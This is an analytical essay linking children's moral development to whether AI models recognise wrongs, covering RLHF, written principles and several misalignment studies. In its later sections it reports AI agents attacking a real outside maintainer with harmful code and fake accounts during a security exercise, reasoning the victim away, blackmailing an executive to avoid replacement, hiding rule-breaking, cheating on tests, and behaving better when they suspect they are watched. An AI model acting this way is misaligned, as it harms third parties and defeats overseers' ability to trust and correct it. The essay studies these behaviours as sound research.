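Preschoolers explain their obedience differently depending on whom they obey. In *Children's Justifications for Their Adult and Peer-Directed Compliant (Prosocial and Nonprosocial) Behaviors*, Eisenberg, Lundy and colleagues (1985) watched children in their classrooms and questioned them just after they had done what someone asked. Children often said they had obeyed an adult because of authority or punishment. They seldom gave these reasons for obeying another child, and more often mentioned the other child's needs or friendship. Of the acts that children requested, 76 percent directly benefited someone, compared with 32 percent of those that adults requested. But even when Eisenberg and colleagues looked only at helpful acts, children still mentioned punishment more often when they had obeyed adults, and others' needs more often when they had obeyed children.

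Kruger tested Piaget's claim directly in *The Effect of Peer and Adult-Child Transactive Discussions on Moral Reasoning* (1992). She randomly assigned 48 girls, aged about eight and a half, to discuss two dilemmas about fair sharing with either a friend or their mother until the pair agreed. She scored each girl's reasoning before and afterwards on a scale with ten points between levels. Scores rose from 32.77 to 35.34 for girls paired with friends, and from 31.97 to 32.46 for girls paired with mothers.

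That is a gain of about a quarter of a level, measured on the same day, and the difference between the groups is only just statistically significant. The difference may come from how the girls talked with each partner. In the transcripts, they spontaneously criticised or developed the other person's idea in about 12 percent of their turns with friends ("Your idea might get the little girl in trouble") but 3 percent with mothers, mostly because the mothers asked questions and the girls answered them. Girls whose mothers did argue with them as equals tended to reason better afterwards (r = 0.60). So the style of the conversation may matter more than the partner's age, although Kruger found no such correlation among the pairs of friends.

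A much larger trial supports the same conclusion. *Improving children's collective and individual moral reasoning through small-group discussions* (Gasser, Preisig and colleagues, 2026) studied 704 Swiss children aged about ten, in 41 classrooms. In 21 of the classrooms, teachers learned to hand over control of discussions, and their pupils spent the school year discussing four children's books about groups that exclude someone. The other classrooms had ordinary literature lessons. In essays about a conflict between fairness and loyalty to friends, children in the discussion classrooms gave more moral reasons (a rate ratio of 1.67), and their odds of considering both fairness and loyalty were about twice as high.

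The programme taught children to give reasons, but they gave no more reasons based on loyalty to the group than the other children did. This suggests that they had come to see the fairness of the case more clearly, rather than simply learning to write more reasons. However, the books were all about exclusion, and an essay about an imaginary group doesn't show what a child notices in the playground.

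Adults can also teach the reason for a rule by pointing to the victim, as in "Look, she's crying because you took her bear." Psychologists call this induction. *Parental discipline, child inhibitory control and prosocial behaviors* (Yavuz, Dys and Malti, 2022) describes the psychologist Martin Hoffman's explanation of why induction should work better than harsh punishment. Punishment can leave a child too frightened or too angry at his mother to think about the girl he upset. In the paper's study of 301 Canadian children aged four, six and eight, parents who used more induction had more sympathetic children, and the more sympathetic children were more helpful. However, the same parents reported both the discipline and their children's kindness, and a child who already cares about others may be easier to reason with.

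A child who can see the harm an act causes may need hardly any help to learn that the act is wrong. This would fit Turiel's finding that many three- and four-year-olds think hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it.

Dahl (2016), in *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, observed 26 families at home when the children were 14, 19 and 24 months old. Mothers gave more direct commands and compromised less when children used force on someone than when they did something inconvenient or dangerous to themselves. The children also obeyed more and protested less when told not to use force. A toddler could learn from her mother's response alone that hurting people is different from other things she is told not to do, before she understands why.

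From about age three, children object when one person wrongs another, even if they have nothing to gain. But *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims* notes that they also object when someone breaks the rules of a simple game. Speaking up for a victim is therefore only weak evidence that a child knows why the act was wrong. It is better evidence if the child can say which acts would still be wrong without a rule against them.

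### Learning ethics as one learns a language

Children learn to speak grammatically long before anyone teaches them grammar. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, argues that they learn ethics in much the same way, and that machines might too.

An infant constantly forms expectations and corrects them when they fail. People matter most to her, so she learns to predict them, which requires some idea of what they want and believe. Because predictions based only on her own point of view are often wrong, she learns to represent a situation as it is for everyone involved, much as a foraging animal learns a map of its territory as well as its own route to food. She also watches how adults treat one another and works out who is competent and who can be trusted, including people who have never done anything for her. A child can learn all this without being taught a moral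 theory, and once she can represent what others need, how her actions will affect them and who means well, she has most of the abilities required to detect harm, deceit and unfairness.

Railton thinks adults' moral intuitions also come from models of this kind, and supports this with polls of his students. In one story, you can save five workers from a runaway trolley by beckoning to a man across the track, who will step in front of it and die. Some 60 to 70 percent of students said you should not. In another, you wave the five workers off the track, but a man standing beside it sees you, steps in the same direction and is killed. Here 70 to 90 percent said you should wave. Both gestures save five people and kill one, but most students would trust a roommate less for beckoning, while most said waving would not change their trust. Railton suggests that people judge an act partly by imagining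 what sort of person would do it.

He calls the polls only suggestive. The students may have lost trust in the roommate because they had already judged the beckoning wrong, in which case the loss of trust would not explain that judgment.

Evidence from language models supports part of Railton's account. Zhu and Lazar found that even small models, which learned by predicting text, can list most of what matters in a dilemma. It is harder to explain why a good predictor would give any weight to the people whose behaviour it predicts, since a con artist can predict his victims well without doing so. Railton says that a machine needn't feel what others feel, but must "accord intrinsic weight" to their goals. He also supposes that children start out curious and willing to trust and cooperate until experience teaches them otherwise. These dispositions play much the same role in his account as the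 social instincts do in Darwin's.

Railton expects intelligent machines to cooperate because communities of cooperators learn more than communities of exploiters. A manipulator can benefit from a trusting community but could not have built one. This argument applies well to a machine that depends on what others know, but it is weaker for one that could find out most things by itself or do well by exploiting a community other people maintain.

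### Building a moral machine from the bottom up

Engineers who want to build a moral machine can program in a moral theory or let the machine learn from cases. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, favours the second, bottom-up approach. People disagree about which theory is right, and two programmers can turn the same theory into quite different machines. Calculating all the consequences of an act can take more time and memory than any computer has. People who apply a theory well also use a great deal of judgment that the theory doesn't contain.

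Stenseke's alternative draws on Aristotle, who observed that the young can excel at geometry but not at practical wisdom, because wisdom concerns particular cases and takes long experience. A machine built on this model would acquire something like virtues through practice. Stenseke has tried the idea with simulated agents that face dilemmas from game theory. He also wants designers to start from the kind of work a machine will do. A booking assistant would learn what accessible rooms are for, what clients reasonably expect and what staff owe to guests before anyone asked whether it followed a moral theory such as Kant's.

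This approach suits the hotel, where no short list of principles would cover every case. But a machine that learns from a practice also learns the faults in that practice. If the staff routinely give accessible rooms to whoever complains loudest, the assistant will learn to do the same. Stenseke's simulated agents also need a reward to learn from, which a person has to choose.

### Training on what people prefer

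For most language models, much of that reward comes from people's preferences. Once a model has trained on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback usually goes like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Many people do this many times.
2. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives an answer *A* a score *r*(*A*). They adjust it until the formula 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*))) gives a good estimate of the chance that a person would prefer *A* to *B*. If the scores are 2 and 1, the estimate is 73 percent.
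3. The first model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from how it wrote before, since it might otherwise find odd text that the reward model overrates.

This procedure measures which of two answers a person preferred, or would probably have preferred, after reading both. It does not measure harm. Children also learn from approval, but according to Churchland they are attached to the people whose approval they seek.

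Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that training a model to win human approval can fail to produce what developers want. They trained models with human feedback on reading questions and programming tasks, then gave people a few minutes to check the answers. The training didn't improve the models' performance on the tasks, but it made them better at persuading people that their answers were right. On the reading questions, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent.

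### Two assistants with the same reward

Suppose a company trains two booking assistants on 1,000 cases. In 500, nobody else needs the room, and raters give a point for booking it. In the other 500, another guest needs the room, which is recorded in a note, and raters give a point for not booking it. Both assistants earn all 1,000 points.

One of them, the harm tracker, has learned not to book a room if the booking would harm someone. The other, the approval tracker, has learned not to book a room if raters would see the harm, so it would still make a harmful booking when the raters can't see what the assistant sees. In all 1,000 training cases the raters could see what the assistant saw, so the two rules always gave the same result.

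Then the front desk starts sending its notes through a channel that doesn't appear in the record the raters read.

| Case | *h* | *v* | Harm tracker | Approval tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else needs the room | 0 | 1 | Books | Books |
| A guest needs it, and raters see the note | 1 | 1 | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| A guest needs it, and raters don't see the note | 1 | 0 | Leaves it | Books |

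A million more cases like the original thousand would not distinguish the two assistants. Adding cases with hidden notes, scored by raters in the usual way, would make things worse. The raters would see one assistant finish the job and the other turn down a room that looks fine, so they would reward the assistant that tracks approval and train the concern for harm out of the other. To favour the assistant that tracks harm, the company would need scores from someone who knows what happened to the guest.

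Real models are unlikely to be purely one or the other. In *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?*, the bioethicist Larry Churchill (2026) thinks some recent AI agents were close to the approval tracker. They broke legal and ethical limits and then hid what they had done, apparently to avoid losing reward. He concludes that any moral awareness they had was of the most elementary kind, based on reward and punishment. His reading is plausible, but people who know why an act was wrong also hide it, so the concealment doesn't establish what the agents recognised.

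### Written principles

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic replaced human judgments of harmfulness with a list of written principles and a model to apply them. The model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle, and the researchers used these choices to train a reward model. The rest of the method was the same as with human feedback.

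The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people, but most of it explains what Anthropic wants and why. Claude itself uses the text to produce training material, including rankings of possible replies and conversations in which the constitution is relevant.

Anthropic prefers explanation to rules partly because training a model to follow a narrow rule may change its behavior more broadly. Suppose developers trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone brings up an emotional topic, even when this doesn't serve the person. Besides the rule, Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and carry that over to everything else. Hoffman had a similar worry about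 punishment, which he thought turned children's attention from the victim to themselves.

Written principles can correct a rater's inattention. A grader told to consider third parties will take the other guest into account, whom a hurried human might forget. But the grader still reads only the record, so it will miss a hidden note. A model could also learn to write movingly about third parties because that scores well, which is the moral ventriloquism Kasat and colleagues suspected. Its behavior in situations unlike its training would show whether it has learned more than that.

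### When a bad lesson spreads

Some of the best evidence on this comes from models that researchers trained to behave badly. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary help with code and the assistant supplied code with security holes, without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions about other things, the trained model gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

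In a control experiment, the assistant supplied the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. The model's answers to other questions stayed normal. The spread therefore seems to have depended on what supplying the code implied about how the assistant treats people, rather than on the code itself.

Researchers later looked for what the bad behaviours have in common inside a model. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with the misbehaviour, and removing that pattern also reduced misbehaviour in models trained on other kinds of bad examples. Researchers at OpenAI found a similar pattern that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. They also found that training a misaligned model on a few hundred examples of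 good behaviour was enough to bring it largely back to normal.

These results are strong evidence that the models have a general representation linking sabotaged code, dangerous medical advice and contempt for humanity. They probably learned it mostly in pre-training, since a few thousand lines of bad code contain nothing about enslaving anyone. The later training seems to have strengthened a tendency that was already there.

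The model may be representing a type of character, the villain, learned from many stories, rather than wrongness itself. The two overlap heavily because villains in stories usually do wrong. They differ when respectable people commit wrongs that their society accepts, as slaveholders did for centuries. A model that recognised only villainy could miss those wrongs.

Researchers at Anthropic reported a related experiment in November 2025. Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks by making tests pass without solving the problem. It then misbehaved in other ways, such as trying to sabotage AI safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

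Here the model was rewarded for the same act with and without permission, yet it learned different things about how to behave elsewhere, so it must have been sensitive to whether it was breaking a rule. But permission can reasonably make cheating on an exercise acceptable, unlike hitting someone. The experiment is therefore equally consistent with a model that tracks what its developers forbid and one that tracks what is wrong. A more informative test would give a model permission to do something that plainly hurts a third party, then check whether it still behaved worse elsewhere.

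### Reasons compared with examples

If explanations teach children more than punishment does, they might also help models to generalise. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported on a model trained to recall written principles against deception and reason from them before acting. In tests, its rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But after the training, the model also remarked more often that it was probably being tested, and it broke rules less often when it thought so. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model's belief that it was being tested, as one would expect if it had only learned to track approval.

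Anthropic compared reasons and examples more directly in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using tests that tempt an AI agent to do something seriously wrong in pursuit of a goal. Training on examples of a model resisting such temptations reduced the misconduct rate only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on the same responses, rewritten to include the model's reasoning about its values, reduced it to 3 percent.

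The test cases resembled the training cases, so even 3 percent could reflect a fairly narrow lesson. More impressively, Anthropic got a similar improvement by training on conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. What the model learned about other people's choices apparently carried over to its own, as it would if the model had learned what made those choices wrong. It may also have learned more about what a conscientious adviser is like and then behaved like one.

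Chloe Li and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the example of the two booking assistants. They first trained some models on documents explaining that an assistant liked certain cheeses because it supported American products, and others on documents explaining that it liked them because it valued affordability. They then trained both groups on identical examples of the assistant expressing a liking for those cheeses. Afterwards, the first group expressed pro-American views on other subjects, while the second favoured whatever was affordable. When the documents were about safety instead, the method cut one model's misconduct in tests like Anthropic's from 54 to 7 percent. Documents that explained the values behind the rules worked better than documents that gave only the rules.

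So an explanation can determine which general lesson a model draws from examples that fit several. This is much of what a parent hopes to achieve by pointing to the crying child. But the method worked for patriotism and thrift, and there is no obvious reason it wouldn't also work for the idea that disabled guests are bad for business. The models in this experiment took up whichever reason their documents supplied, whereas children sometimes reject the reasons adults give them. Kohlberg's son, for example, kept refusing meat despite his parents' arguments.

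## When a system recognises a wrong and commits it anyway

Suppose the booking assistant writes, "Another guest needs this room, so taking it would be wrong," and then takes it. It has given the right reason and reached the right conclusion. Whether it was morally aware depends partly on whether anyone can recognise a wrong without being at all inclined to avoid it.

Internalists think a system can't sincerely judge an act wrong without having some motivation to avoid it. The philosopher Michael Smith points out that people's motives reliably follow their moral opinions. If an argument on the eve of an election convinces someone that she ought to vote for the other party, we expect her to want to vote for it. If she said "you've convinced me" but felt no inclination to vote for it, we would doubt that she meant it.

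An internalist can still accept that the assistant judged sincerely if its commission motivated it more strongly than its judgment did. Smith also allows that depression or exhaustion can break the link between judgment and motivation in someone who isn't fully rational at the time.

Externalists think the motivation comes from something separate, such as a wish to do what is right, and that this wish is so common we overlook it. One of their better examples is a depressed man who used to help his neighbours and no longer cares to. It's hard to believe he has stopped knowing they need help. Internalists often reply, following R. M. Hare, that amoralists and others who feel no motivation use "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong.

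That reply seems forced when applied to the depressed man, who meant the word in the ordinary way last year and hasn't changed his mind about anything since. It is harder to dismiss when applied to a language model, which learned the word entirely from other people's use of it.

The recognition-only definition of moral awareness is externalist, since it requires an agent only to notice that something counts against an act. But if recognition needn't affect conduct, much of the evidence for it must come from what a system says, and language models can produce fluent moral statements without necessarily recognising a wrong.

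### How far people act on their judgments

In 1980 the psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed more than seventy studies that compared people's moral reasoning with their conduct. Most found some link, but the evidence was stronger for delinquency than for honesty and altruism. Blasi found little sign that people at Kohlberg's postconventional level were better than others at resisting social pressure when they had to act.

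Later work is roughly consistent with this picture. In 2006 Geert Jan Stams and colleagues combined 50 studies and found that juvenile delinquents reasoned at lower stages than other young people, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. That difference is large, but it is between extreme groups. Across ordinary behaviour, stage of reasoning is usually estimated to account for 10 to 15 percent of the variation, the figure Jordan reports.

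Blasi explained the gap by moral identity, or how central being a good person is to someone's sense of self. Thinking "I'm not the kind of person who does that" gives someone a reason to act on their moral judgment, one that a cleverer but less committed reasoner lacks. This is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain the gap. Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer pooled 111 studies in 2016 and found a correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour, which means that identity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in behaviour.

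Lack of self-control explains some of the remaining cases. It explains a student copying an answer in a panic better than an accountant falsifying the books every quarter for ten years.

The accountant has probably rationalised the fraud. In 1997 Daniel Batson and colleagues asked students to divide two tasks between themselves and a stranger. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets and the other was dull. The researchers told the students that most people consider a coin toss the fairest method, and gave them a coin. About half the students tossed it, and roughly nine in ten of those gave themselves the better task, though a fair toss would have given it to them only half the time. Some had presumably decided after the toss what heads meant, or tossed again. In a later group who sat facing a mirror, students who tossed the coin gave themselves the better task about half the time.

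These samples were small, but the behaviour is familiar. The students knew what fairness required well enough to go through the motions of it.

### A stranger's software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network as a security exercise. AISI had deliberately given the model access to the real internet and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. In one run, after permitted methods failed, the model turned to a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted harmful code to the project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

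The maintainer never did, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

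The model had described its targets as "personas", so it may have mistaken the maintainer for a character in the exercise, and that mistake might excuse it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this by replaying the run with better information (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

During a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, so that the record doesn't outgrow what the model can read at once. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then used each version in two ways:

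- They let the model carry on with the task for up to 50 turns, inside a simulator that made up the responses and had no internet connection. They did this 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16.
- Separately, they asked the model direct questions, such as whether going on would harm a real person.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would do harm. The clarifications did not change its behaviour, and with all 16 in place it still attacked in every run.

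Finally, the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and it attacked in 3 runs out of 25. Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find those three attacks concerning, but the other 22 runs may matter more for the question of moral awareness. The prohibition had a large effect, whereas sixteen facts about a victim had none, so in this setting the model responded far more to what it was allowed to do than to whom it would hurt.

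In September 2026, Anthropic analysed a similar earlier incident. Another of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers replayed the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But prohibitions don't reliably stop models either. Some of AISI's exercises mistakenly put the only intended route off limits, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs.

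Mythos 5 was the worst case, but five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in replays where, when asked, they said a real person would be harmed. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's.

### Explaining the victim away

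When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was not. It inferred that the project's owner was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes took the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was made up, even though Mythos 5 itself came out in June 2026.

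Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments like these. All supported the conclusion that would let the model finish its task, which was that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models used such arguments less often, so a general weakness at reasoning doesn't explain them. The longer Mythos 5 worked on the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer wasn't real.

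For its September analysis, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence that the model had seen during an earlier task, without the preceding history. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real than the model had been during the task. So the model could interpret the evidence properly, but something about being in the middle of the task stopped it from doing so.

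This resembles Batson's students and their coin. It may also be indirect evidence of recognition, because if the maintainer didn't matter to the agent, it would have no need to argue that the maintainer didn't exist. But training that rewarded finished tasks and discouraged reasoning that openly admits to harm could produce the same arguments without any recognition. Anthropic looked for a cause in its training and found no definitive one. It did find places where Mythos 5 noted that its next step would work whether the system was real or simulated, which suggests that the answer had little effect on what the model did.

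### Did newer models improve?

AISI also built 100 new simulated exercises and ran eight models through them. The table lists each company's models roughly from older to newer. It shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for holding back |
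|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |

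GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect records, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it didn't expect the attack to work. A model with the same priorities but better hacking skills might have gone ahead. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) confirms that OpenAI's newer model attacked more than its predecessors, so the improvement is specific to Anthropic and not a general trend.

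The cause is uncertain even for Anthropic. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that someone was testing its alignment in only 2 percent of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. A model that suspects such a test generally doesn't attack. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they thought they were being watched. The training explanation has some independent support, since Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

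Suspecting that a scenario is fake doesn't always make a model more careful. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it still attacked more than any model except Mythos 5. A model may go ahead because it thinks the victim is fake, or hold back because it thinks someone is testing it. Neither reaction is much evidence of how it would treat someone it believed was real.

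### Stated values and choices elsewhere

Other experiments have compared models' stated values with their choices in less dramatic settings. In 2025 Hua Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanushree Mitra asked models how strongly they held various values, then had them choose between actions that expressed or violated those values, in situations set in twelve cultures. The stated values often failed to predict the choices. Zhuojun Gu, Quan Wang and Shuchu Han compared the principles models endorsed with their decisions in concrete dilemmas, and found that minor changes to a prompt often reversed a choice.

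Both experiments use written choices rather than actions, so they compare two kinds of statement. They show that a model's answers about its values are unstable, but not that it held a value and acted against it. People show a similar inconsistency when they endorse honesty in general but tell a host that they enjoyed a bad dinner.

Agents with tools provide a closer comparison. In June 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email and let them discover that an executive planned to replace them. Many blackmailed the executive, and some acknowledged in their reasoning that this was unethical before doing it. In one version, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it said it thought the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those where it said it was being tested.

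Anthropic describes a milder case from 2026. Claude Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical, and then talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business.

### Untriggered, outweighed or only words

The simplest explanation for Mythos 5's conduct is that it could recognise the harm but didn't while it was working on the task. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs in AISI's replays contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the models resemble the medical students who found more technical issues every year but no more ethical ones. XenoSpectrum adds that models attacked less when they recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun. AISI's replays started just before the harmful submission, after a long stretch of preparation, when the models were unlikely to reconsider.

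This can't be the full explanation, because by the end the model's own summary of its work contained up to 16 reminders that the maintainer was real. In some runs, the model also reasoned about harm and then continued.

In those runs the goal may have outweighed the harm. This fits well with the biased arguments and with Mythos 5 giving up mostly for practical reasons. But if the maintainer's interests had carried much weight, making the harm more certain should have stopped at least a few of the attacks, and it stopped none. Either those interests carried very little weight, or the biased arguments kept the harm from ever seeming likely during the task.

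The model may also have written "this would harm a real person" in what Hare called the inverted-commas sense, repeating a moral judgement that others would make without making it itself. Training may have taught it to answer questions about harm correctly without connecting the answers to what it does with tools. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that alignment training carried over to questions better than to long tasks. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its reply. This is slight evidence that the answers were not just for show, since a model merely reciting the approved view would be expected to be less willing.

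Two changes to the replay would help separate these explanations. The first adds a harmless way to finish the task that is just as quick and as likely to work, without mentioning any rule. The second leaves only the harmful route and makes the model state, immediately before it acts, who would be hurt.

| Explanation | With an equally good harmless route | After stating who would be hurt |
|---|---|---|
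| Recognition was never triggered | Takes either route | Stops |
| The goal outweighed the harm | Takes the harmless route | Carries on |
| The judgment was only words | Takes either route | Carries on |

A model has a reason to prefer the harmless route without being reminded of the victim only if it gives the harm some weight. An internalist would want to see that preference before calling the model's judgment sincere. An externalist wouldn't insist on it, but would need other evidence of sincerity, such as an internal state that tracks harm both when the model answers questions and when it acts.

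The test could mislead if the model identified it as a test, since a model that behaves well only when tested would also take the harmless route. The researchers could check by asking each model afterwards what the exercise was for. When AISI did this with its 100 exercises, Mythos 5 identified the exercise as an alignment test 45 percent of the time.
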